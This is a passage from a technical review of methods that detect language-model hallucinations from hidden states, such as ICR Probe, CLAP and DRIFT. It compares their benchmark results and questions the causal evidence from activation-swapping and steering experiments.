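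The biggest question is what the inputs were, because *OpenHalDet* doesn't explain how it calculated the stored vector. In the original study, the untrained ICR score from layer 10 of Llama-3-8B reached 0.745 on HaluEval. A network trained on the scores from all layers should be able to do roughly as well, but the network in *OpenHalDet* reached only 0.649 with Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests a difference in the features, the answers or the training, but it is unclear which.

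*OpenHalDet* acknowledges that its implementations may not match every original configuration. Its result is therefore weak evidence that the ICR score contains no useful information, and better evidence that other implementations can easily lose the method's advantage. Running the original code on the benchmark's stored answers would show which explanation is right.

The single-layer results don't depend on a search for the best layer. SAPLMA used the last layer in the saved data by default. MIND, which combines the final layer's last-token state with the average of that layer's states over the answer, averaged 0.74 to 0.76 across the 17 datasets. A probe on several layers would have to beat these scores to justify the extra inputs.

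### A better result, in AURORA

The ICR Probe did much better in *AURORA* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2026). *AURORA* compares it with HARP, which projects hidden states onto a subspace derived from the model's output matrix, and with the paper's own detector, which uses gradients. These gradients indicate how the model's weights would change if it trained on the answer. All the detectors used the same sampled data.

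The study reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated answers a detector flags and the share of correct answers it passes. The table averages results over four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters each.

| Detector | HaluEval | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICR Probe | 0.968 | 0.946 | 0.950 | 0.742 |
| HARP | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.987 | 0.889 |

We can convert these figures, which aren't AUROCs, into lower limits on AUROC. A detector with balanced accuracy b at some cut-off has an AUROC of at least 2b - 1. For Llama-3-8B on HaluEval, the ICR Probe's balanced accuracy was 0.9625, so its AUROC was at least 0.925. The original study reported an AUROC of 0.760 for the same model family and dataset.

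The jump probably comes from the answers. Zhang, Zhang and Zheng sampled HaluEval's labelled correct and incorrect responses, which have the wording problem described earlier. They don't explain how they obtained the wrong answers for the other datasets. But HARP trained on HotpotQA scored 0.92 to 0.99 on TriviaQA and only 0.61 to 0.77 on SQuAD, so the wrong answers in HotpotQA and TriviaQA may share some pattern that has little to do with whether a claim is true.

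HARP beat the ICR Probe in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 0.06. This suggests that hidden states contained at least as much usable information as the ICR scores. The result doesn't compare one layer with many, because Zhang, Zhang and Zheng don't specify which layer or layers HARP used. They say they reported each baseline at its best cut-off by default, which would make both methods' scores somewhat too high.

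A third paper, *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tests a baseline called "ICR" on long reasoning. The paper's description of ICR Probe doesn't match the published method, so the results are poor evidence about ICR Probe, whichever code the researchers ran.

These results are still some evidence against complicated features. The study compared "ICR" with a probe on hidden states from one layer, averaged over the text so far. When the task was to judge the reasoning at its final step, the single-layer probe had AUROCs of 0.611, 0.787 and 0.913 on three models, compared with 0.574, 0.559 and 0.856 for ICR. The single-layer probe also did better on all three models, by 0.03 to 0.12, when the researchers scored every step.

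### Letting a probe choose among layers

A probe can use many layers without calculating updates at all. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, start from the idea that the most informative layer may differ between tasks. Their detector, CLAP, lets a small attention mechanism decide how much to use each one:

1. Take the hidden state at the end of the answer from every layer.
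2. Compress each state to 128 numbers with a learned matrix.
3. Treat the compressed states as a sequence, in layer order, with a learned summary vector at the start.
4. Run a transformer of one or two layers over the sequence, so that the summary vector can collect information from the others.
5. Feed the summary vector to a linear classifier.

CLAP's attention weights depend on the answer, so it can rely on layer 12 for one answer and layer 28 for another. A linear probe on the concatenated states uses the same weights for every answer.

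Suresh and colleagues tested five models on factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and reasoning questions from StrategyQA. They compared CLAP with linear and non-linear probes on the last layer. The table gives average AUROC, using the better of the two last-layer probes for each model.

| Model | Last layer | CLAP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.777 | 0.781 | 0.004 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.858 | 0.866 | 0.008 |
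| Vicuna-7B | 0.884 | 0.885 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.712 | 0.727 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.016 |

The average gain is about 0.009. The researchers also tested answers sampled at a higher temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random. When the training data included such answers, the gains ranged from 0 to 0.020. Without them in training, CLAP scored 0.743 on Llama-7B's sampled answers, below the non-linear probe's 0.775. The labels for the factual questions came from word overlap with a reference answer, so some of these small differences may reflect labelling errors.

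The last layer is also an easy baseline to beat, because a probe on another layer often does better. For a stronger test, Suresh and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer and tried several automatic ways of choosing among them. They used 20 pairs of training and test datasets, with factual questions from different domains. The table gives CLAP's relative gain in AUROC over each approach.

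| How the baseline uses its layer probes | CLAP's average gain | Range over five models |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 3.9% | 0.9% to 6.3% |
| Layer with the best validation accuracy | 1.4% | -1.6% to 3.6% |
| Most confident layer for each answer | 0.7% | -2.2% to 4.9% |
| Majority vote of all layers | 3.6% | 1.3% to 5.9% |

Choosing a layer with validation data removes about two-thirds of CLAP's advantage over the last layer. Choosing the most confident probe for each answer removes even more and needs no labels from the new domain. Majority voting uses every layer but barely outperforms the last layer alone, so access to all the layers doesn't by itself improve detection much. The percentages are relative, so a gain of 1.4% on an AUROC of 0.57 is an increase of 0.008.

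Suresh and colleagues also used Llama-7B to test whether CLAP's attention mechanism was necessary, comparing CLAP with simpler probes that concatenated the layers' states, with or without compressing them first. The last two columns show how well the probes transfer to questions about which country a city is in.

| Probe | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA to cities | Natural Questions to cities |
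|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value of each entry across layers | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.509 | 0.518 |
| Concatenated, 128 numbers per layer | 0.827 | 0.870 | 0.567 | 0.541 |
| Concatenated, 4,096 numbers per layer | 0.831 | 0.871 | 0.575 | 0.539 |
| CLAP, two attention layers | 0.820 | 0.866 | 0.574 | 0.558 |

Concatenation did slightly better than CLAP on the original datasets. CLAP led by 0.017 to 0.019 in the last column, but its scores there had a standard deviation of 0.026 across three training runs. The CLAP paper calls its transfer gains significant, which these figures don't support. As with DRIFT, most of the benefit seems to come from the hidden states, and combining them more elaborately adds little.

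### Which benefits hold up?

Cross-layer features improve accuracy slightly in some settings. In most of the comparisons above, probes that use several layers score 0 to 0.02 AUROC higher than probes that use one. Derogar Odolou and colleagues found a similarly small gain when they compared neurons from many layers with the best layer's hidden state. The lead originally reported for the ICR Probe on SQuAD is larger, but no independent study has confirmed it.

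The available comparisons mostly compare one kind of feature with another. A better way to measure what the ICR score adds would be to train one probe on the best layer's hidden state and a second on the same state plus the ICR scores, using the same answers and tokens for both. The second probe should have a separate regularization penalty for each group of inputs, because otherwise a few dozen ICR scores could have little influence next to thousands of hidden-state values. If adding the ICR scores didn't raise AUROC, they would probably be redundant for that task.

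Whether cross-layer features transfer better to new datasets is less certain. In its original transfer tests, the ICR Probe's performance dropped slightly less than SAPLMA's, at least for Gemma-2. But in *AURORA*, its balanced accuracy on datasets it hadn't trained on averaged 0.58 to 0.70, depending on the model. HARP averaged 0.63 to 0.91 after the same training and did better on all four models. CLAP often transfers better than a last-layer probe, but its advantage over a probe on a well-chosen layer is small. DRIFT's transfer scores averaged about 0.50. Hussain and Kantarcioglu didn't run the same test on SAPLMA or the concatenated states, so the differences between layers may not be why DRIFT transferred poorly.

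Cross-layer features haven't been shown to need fewer labelled answers either. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu varied the amount of training data on TruthfulQA, DRIFT and SAPLMA both came close to their best scores with 250 examples. The ICR Probe has a better theoretical case for needing fewer because its input is short, but it was always trained on 8,000 answers in its original study. *OpenHalDet* includes a small run with up to 100 examples from each of four datasets, about 60 for training and 20 for testing. SAPLMA averaged 0.583 and the ICR Probe 0.532. With so few test answers, that gap could easily be chance, but the run doesn't show an advantage for the shorter input.

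Using many layers reduces the risk of choosing a bad one, especially when the task changes, since the best layer for one dataset may not be the best for another. But a layer that isn't the best often performs nearly as well. In Llama-3.3-70B, layer 64 was the best of the six tested on TruthfulQA and only 0.003 behind the best on HaluBench. The streaming study also found fairly small differences between layers when it averaged the states within each reasoning step. For a model like Llama-3.3-70B, a fixed layer at about 80% of the model's depth would be a reasonable first choice, and it could be checked on a small validation set. DRIFT uses four layers, but someone still has to choose them.

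The claim that these detectors are easier to interpret is mostly untested. DRIFT's weights are hard to interpret because some of its inputs are sums of others, so many different sets of weights give the same score. The penalty selects one set, but a large weight on a pair of layers doesn't mean the model makes its mistake there. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also propose using DRIFT's weights to steer the model away from hallucination, but don't test this. Suresh and colleagues leave the role of each layer in CLAP to future work.

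Cross-layer features add little computation compared with sampling several answers. The model computes every layer's hidden state anyway, so a detector only has to save and process more of them. In *OpenHalDet*, SAPLMA took 4.6 seconds to handle up to 100 examples and the ICR Probe took 13 seconds, while most methods that needed five extra answers took about 435 seconds or more.

The methods differ more in memory use. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured 635 megabytes for SAPLMA, 2,539 for the concatenated states and 4,243 for DRIFT. With the hidden states already loaded, the three methods took 0.11, 0.54 and 1.19 seconds per answer, respectively. Applying a linear probe to 49,164 numbers should take well under a millisecond, so most of that time must be spent on other work, such as preparing the features or fitting the probe. A better implementation could probably make all three much faster,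 but DRIFT would still use more memory than the concatenated states without detecting hallucinations any better.

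## Uncertainty, confident error and causal tests

Many of these detectors have AUROCs well above chance, but that score doesn't show what they detect. A detector might respond to the model's uncertainty, to falsehood, to missing support in a document, or just to the kind of question the model tends to get wrong. Question type explains a large part of some results, and uncertainty probably can't explain all of the rest. Researchers have also changed models' activations to test what causes hallucination. These experiments show that hidden states affect what a model writes, but they don't show that the patterns used by detectors cause hallucination.

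### Telling the explanations apart

Each of the simpler explanations predicts that a detector will fail a particular test:

| If the detector responds only to | It should fall to chance on |
|---|---|
| Question difficulty | Right and wrong answers to the same question |
| Uncertainty | Right and wrong answers given with equal uncertainty |
| Missing support | True and false claims that are all absent from the document |

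A detector of falsehood should pass all three. Its prediction should also flip when adding "not" makes a true statement false. SAPLMA fails this negation test. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes earlier work in which negating the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance.

Question difficulty is the easiest of these explanations to overlook. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, trained linear probes on MLP activations from four models answering medical questions. AUROC was 0.77 to 0.86, pooled over four datasets with very different error rates. BioMistral-7B, for example, was wrong on 61% of one dataset and 4.5% of another. Their published counts make it possible to calculate the AUROC of a "detector" that knows only which dataset a question came from:

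| Model | Dataset alone | Probe, all datasets | Probe, MedQA only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

For PMC-LLaMA, knowing only which dataset a question comes from works almost as well as the probe. Within MedQA, the largest dataset, the probes for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA are only modestly better than chance. Llama's probe clearly detects something beyond the dataset, though that could be the difficulty of individual questions.

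Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted how often the model would hallucinate on each of 61 prompts, with a correlation of 0.78. But the probe had mostly learned to recognise which of six categories a prompt belonged to, such as arithmetic, questions about invented things, or sentences with a false premise. Within the three categories large enough to test, none of the correlations was statistically significant (-0.05 for invented things, -0.20 for false premises and 0.45 for ordinary facts).

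Calibration tests don't solve this problem. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are hallucinated. A detector that scored each BioMistral answer at the error rate for its dataset would be perfectly calibrated without examining any answers.

### How much is uncertainty?

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty by how much a model's sampled answers to a question differ in meaning:

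H = - (sum of p_i log p_i)

where p_i is the share of answers with the i-th meaning. If ten answers split 6, 3 and 1, the entropy is 0.90 with natural logarithms. If all ten agree, it is 0, even if they are all wrong.

Some detectors are designed to estimate uncertainty. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) describes each layer's update with eleven numbers, including its relative size, its cosine similarity with the residual stream it is added to and its cosine similarity with the final state. Two of the eleven are always identical, so only ten are distinct. A sparse linear probe estimates uncertainty from these numbers. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) trains probes to predict from hidden states whether semantic entropy is high or low. If these probes succeed, that would show that the hidden states encode uncertainty, but not that they encode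 error.

The entropies in *TriLens* also measure uncertainty, but inside the network. According to the paper, uncertainty tends to fall from layer to layer in correct text, but in hallucinated text it can rise again in a layer where the MLP block retrieves the right token and the context favours the wrong one. If so, a cross-layer feature could detect a conflict that has disappeared by the final prediction, which would be an advantage over measuring uncertainty in the output.

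Published comparisons of the ICR Probe with semantic entropy cover only detection accuracy. Two detectors with the same AUROC can flag different answers, so these comparisons don't show whether ICR scores track uncertainty. A simple first test would be to correlate ICR scores with semantic entropy on the same questions, separately for right and wrong answers.

The best indirect evidence comes from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about scientists and checked separately whether the model had learned the two facts each question depended on. The table gives the AUROC of several detectors on the same answers.

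| Detector | Both facts known | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 |
| SelfCheckGPT (agreement among samples) | 0.593 | 0.580 |
| ICR Probe | 0.573 | 0.569 |
| SAPLMA | 0.671 | 0.657 |
| MiniCheck, given the scientists' profiles | 0.717 | 0.809 |

Semantic entropy barely beats chance, so the model must often repeat the same wrong answer. SAPLMA does better, which suggests that a hidden state carries some information about errors that disagreement among samples doesn't reveal. The model can't be lacking the facts, at least in the first column, though some kinds of question may still be harder than others. The ICR Probe scores about 0.10 lower than SAPLMA and no better than SelfCheckGPT. These results cover only one model and one kind of question, but this is the setting where a detector of conflict between context and memory could have proved useful.

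High-certainty errors aren't rare. Simhi and colleagues found them with every measure of certainty they tried, including semantic entropy, and at a range of cut-offs. Kim and colleagues expect that as models learn to admit when they don't know, a larger share of the remaining errors will be confident ones, which output-based uncertainty measures are worst at detecting.

Kim and colleagues also propose sorting errors by whether any rewording, instruction or sampling setting gets the right answer from the model. If errors made when the model can't access the knowledge differ from errors made when it can, a detector should do better on one kind than the other. Researchers could run this test on the ICR Probe without agreeing on a theory of hallucination.

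### When the same signal points both ways

The activation variance method in *PARALLAX* seems to fail on confident errors because it measures uncertainty. Hussain and Kantarcioglu sampled ten answers per question and measured how much each entry of the hidden state varied among them. A logistic regression on these variances had an AUROC of 0.82 on HaluBench and 0.27 on TruthfulQA. They attribute the reversal to TruthfulQA's questions about common myths, which a model may repeat consistently. Its wrong answers would then vary less than its right ones.

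A single variance threshold can't catch both hesitant and confident errors without also flagging correct answers. Suppose hesitant errors have a variance of 8, correct answers 5 and confident myths 2. Flagging everything above 6 catches the hesitant errors but misses every myth. Lowering the cut-off to 1 catches the myths but also flags every correct answer. Reversing the rule to flag low variance instead would catch the myths but miss the hesitant errors. Adding a second cut-off that flags anything below 3 would work in this example, but real models also answer easy questions with low variance, so it would flag correct answers to those questions too.

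Mixing the two kinds of error can hide the problem. If each dataset contributed half the errors and the correct answers had the same distribution of variances in both, the combined AUROC would be the average of 0.82 and 0.27, or about 0.55. The detector would look barely better than chance, even though variance was informative about each kind of error.

The 0.27 is weak evidence for this argument, though the logic is sound. A logistic regression trained on TruthfulQA should learn that low variance predicts error on that dataset, and therefore score above 0.5. The dataset also seems to pair a true and a false answer to each question, and variances that depend only on the question would be the same for both.

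That pairing could explain the low score even if the model isn't confident in any myths. With a random 80/20 split, the other answer to a test question is usually in the training set with the opposite label. A classifier that memorises its training examples would then predict that label for the test answer and be wrong. Keeping both answers to a question on the same side of the split would test this. The Scientist QA results and those of Simhi and colleagues are better evidence that uncertainty measures miss confident errors.

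### Swapping hidden states between right and wrong runs

Akarlar's main experiment controls for question difficulty by comparing runs of the same prompt. Akarlar sampled each of the 61 prompts 20 times, and 27 of them produced at least two correct and two hallucinated answers. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly 3 times, with Naypyidaw, and wrongly 17 times, with answers such as Yangon. Akarlar labelled the answers by matching them against lists of right and wrong phrases.

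Akarlar then tested whether hidden states from one run could change the outcome of another:

1. Take a correct and a hallucinated run of the same prompt.
2. At one layer, replace the hidden state of the latest token in one run with the corresponding state from the other.
3. Let the model continue writing, and check whether the answer changes from correct to hallucinated or the reverse.

Each test used 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts. Swapping states at the first generated token turned correct runs into hallucinated ones most often at layer 20 (87.5%), and hallucinated runs into correct ones most often at layer 24 (33.3%). Swapping in a state from a correct run of a different prompt repaired 12.5% of hallucinated runs, and sampling the prompt again gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time.

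Akarlar concludes that hallucination is a stable state that a model enters easily and has difficulty leaving. But the two comparison rates above apply only to repair, so the experiment has no matching control for corruption. If the model rarely answers these prompts correctly when resampled, any disruption to a correct run might return it to its usual wrong answer, whether or not the new state came from a hallucinated run.

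According to the per-prompt counts, the model hallucinated 74% to 81% of the time without any swap on the eight prompts with the fewest correct answers (the range reflects a tie for eighth place). That is higher than the 68.5% average corruption rate over all layers. If the experiment used prompts like these, as its low resampling rate suggests, the asymmetry between corruption and repair could largely reflect how often the model gets such prompts wrong without any swap.

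The headline rates are also noisy. Akarlar tested a single swap at layer 20 and the first generated token in three different series of trials:

| Series | Hallucinated runs repaired | Correct runs corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing layers | 20.8% | 87.5% |
| Comparing tokens | 29.2% | 58% to 67% |
| Comparing one swap with several in a row | 12.5% | 58.3% |

The 87.5% is the highest of 28 layers, and the same swap did much less in the later series. Repair averaged 16.0% across layers. If the true repair rate at every layer were 12.5%, the rate for random swaps, the best of 28 independent layers would still reach 33.3% about one time in six. Even without correcting for choosing the best layer, the difference from random swaps is not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.056). Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory.

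Swapping four tokens in a row at layer 20 raised the repair rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. Akarlar takes this as a sign that escaping a hallucination needs sustained effort. A simpler explanation is that four states from a correct run carry more of the correct answer than one.

This is the main limit on what the experiment can show about cause. Two runs of a prompt are identical until the model samples different tokens, so the hidden states after the first token differ because the words differ. A swapped hidden state may encode that the model has just written part of "Yangon" rather than part of "Naypyidaw", and the model then completes that name. The hidden state does cause the change in the answer, but it could do so by encoding a particular word, without any general signal of hallucination.

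The experiment also swaps the whole hidden state, including everything earlier layers added, so it doesn't test the effect of any particular update. A more specific test would use pairs of runs that begin with the same words and diverge later. It would swap only the component that a detector uses, and include a control for corruption, such as swapping in a state from another correct run.

### Hallucination Basins

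*Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) gives a more mathematical version of the same idea. It defines a basin as a ball around a reference state μ_l at each layer. If every layer multiplies the distance to the reference state by a factor α below 1, a hidden state that enters the ball can't leave. With α = 0.9, ten layers reduce the distance to 35% of its starting value. As the state approaches the reference, it loses the information that distinguishes one prompt from another.

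They predict that questions with one right answer produce a clear basin, while summaries and common misconceptions do not. To test this, they compare each answer's distance from the average factual state with its distance from the average hallucinated state, at the layer where the comparison works best. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model | HaluEval questions | MuSiQue questions | HaluEval summaries | TruthfulQA |
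|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.727 | 0.912 | 0.508 | 0.607 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.741 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.669 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.663 | 0.738 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.704 | | | 0.939 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.571 | | | 0.944 |

The four small models fit the prediction, but the two larger ones show the opposite pattern. For these two, detection works very well on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions and much less well on HaluEval questions. Cherukuri and Varshney write that detection on TruthfulQA is near chance for all models, but their own figures contradict this. The larger models had only 1,000 examples per dataset, but sampling error can't explain the gap of 0.37 between the two datasets in Llama-3.1-8B.

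The perfect scores are suspicious too. The prompt templates for HaluEval and MuSiQue include the answer, so the wording problem described earlier applies. The best layer for MuSiQue was layer 1 in one model and layer 3 in two others. That is early for a model to have worked out an answer that requires several facts, but recognising how the wrong answers were written would be easier.

Each of these scores also comes from a single layer, so it measures where the answers lie at that layer, not the shape of their path across layers. The scores show that separation varies a lot with the task and model, but not that layers pull hallucinated states towards a common point.

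One of the theory's theorems gives a lower bound of C log(|A| + 1) on the variance of factual states divided by the variance of hallucinated ones, where |A| is the number of valid answers. The bound rises with |A|, so it should be higher for summaries, which have many valid answers, than for questions with only one. But the measured ratios are higher for questions (1.8 to 10) than for summaries (1.0 to 1.5). The theorem is consistent with these results only if C changes from task to task, in which case it doesn't predict which task has the higher ratio.

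To test causation, Cherukuri and Varshney pushed factual states towards the average hallucinated state and found that the probability of hallucination rose. But that probability was a classifier's score based on hidden states, not on what the model wrote. Pushing a state towards the hallucinated average will normally raise this score, whatever happens to the text. The version of the test that changed states during generation used only five prompts.

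### Steering towards fewer hallucinations

A better causal test is to change the activations and then judge the text the model generates. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to separate supported sentences from ones with an invented detail. They then added the probe's direction once to layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B as it began summarising news articles. GPT-4.1 judged 128 summaries at each strength of the added direction.

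The share of summaries containing a hallucination was 86% at the strongest positive setting and 35% at the strongest negative setting, but the repetition rate rose to 84% at the negative setting. A repetitive summary makes fewer claims, so it has fewer chances to be wrong. The direction affects the output, but it may control how much new content the model adds rather than whether that content has support.

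Another of their results fits this explanation. When O'Neill and colleagues ran the probe over a million passages of ordinary text, the lowest-scoring passages consistently contained repetition. They also compared the steered model with the unsteered model, but not with one steered along a random direction by the same amount. Large changes along many other directions might also increase errors, so that control would help show whether the effect is specific to this direction.

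Vankadaru and colleagues changed the neurons most associated with hallucination, used random sets of neurons as controls, and found almost no effect. Changing the selected neurons altered the output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for the random ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.004 just includes zero. Stronger steering didn't make answers more or less correct, and targeted steering didn't differ significantly from the controls in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

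Some of those tests had little chance of finding an effect. Llama gave 89 wrong answers on one dataset, so a 20% test split contains only about 18 errors to correct. Random neurons are also a demanding control, because 500 of them predicted errors about as well as the selected neurons did. If the signal is spread that widely, intervening on either set may have changed it. The flat response to stronger steering is therefore better evidence against causal control than the comparison with random neurons.

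Akarlar reports a similar failure from preliminary tests. A probe direction identified hallucinations with about 80% accuracy, but removing it from the stream during generation didn't prevent them, and the signal reappeared within two or three steps. Galeone and colleagues' steering experiments, described earlier, also found that a direction could detect perfectly and still steer the model the wrong way.

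The most successful intervention starts from updates rather than a detector. Zou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models*, worked on models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Their method, RUDDER, assumes that the influence of the image fades as the model writes. While the model processes the image and prompt, RUDDER averages the attention outputs at one layer over all the tokens and rescales the result to length 1. It then adds this vector v back at the same layer for each new token:

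new stream = x_(l-1) + a_l + s × v

The strength s depends on the cosine between the current hidden state and v. With the settings for LLaVA-1.5, a cosine of 0 gives half the maximum strength, 0.2 gives about 75% and -0.2 gives about 25%. RUDDER therefore pushes hardest when the state is already aligned with the image. Zou and colleagues chose this to avoid disrupting words such as "the" that have little to do with the image, but it means the method doesn't detect errors and then correct them.

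RUDDER reduced the share of captions that mention an absent object by 24.4% on average, for instance from 50% to about 38%. The researchers allowed only settings that kept at least 95% of the original model's recall of real objects, so the improvement doesn't come mainly from less detailed captions. RUDDER also kept 96% of the normal generation speed.

This is fairly good evidence that strengthening what attention wrote about the input can reduce unsupported content. It fits the "too little attention" half of ReDeEP's account better than any detection result does. But the vector averages over text tokens as well as image tokens, and the method uses no hallucination labels. The result doesn't show that a weak version of this update caused the errors.

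### Cause, consequence or correlate?

In one sense the updates must cause hallucinations, because they produce the final hidden state from which the model predicts the next token. It is less clear whether the feature a detector uses, such as a high ICR score in the middle layers, makes a difference by itself, since many different sets of updates have the same ICR scores and some of them would produce correct answers.

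Some predictive patterns are probably consequences of the wrong answer. The ICR Probe, DRIFT and chain-of-embedding average over the whole answer, so most of their input comes after the model has begun to write it. Once the model has written "Yangon", every later hidden state can reflect that word. A detector might recognise the error the way a separate model reading the text would, which is useful for flagging answers but does little to explain why the error happened. Signals at the end of the prompt can't be consequences of the answer because they come before it, but in Akarlar's experiment they mostly identified the type of question.

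For now, I would treat these update patterns as correlates of hallucination. To show that a pattern causes hallucination, researchers would need to take a run that hallucinated, change the pattern to match a correct run of the same prompt while altering as little else as possible, and check whether the generated answer becomes correct. This change would have to correct more answers than random changes of the same size. The reverse change, applied to correct runs, would also have to make more answers wrong than random changes matched to it in size.
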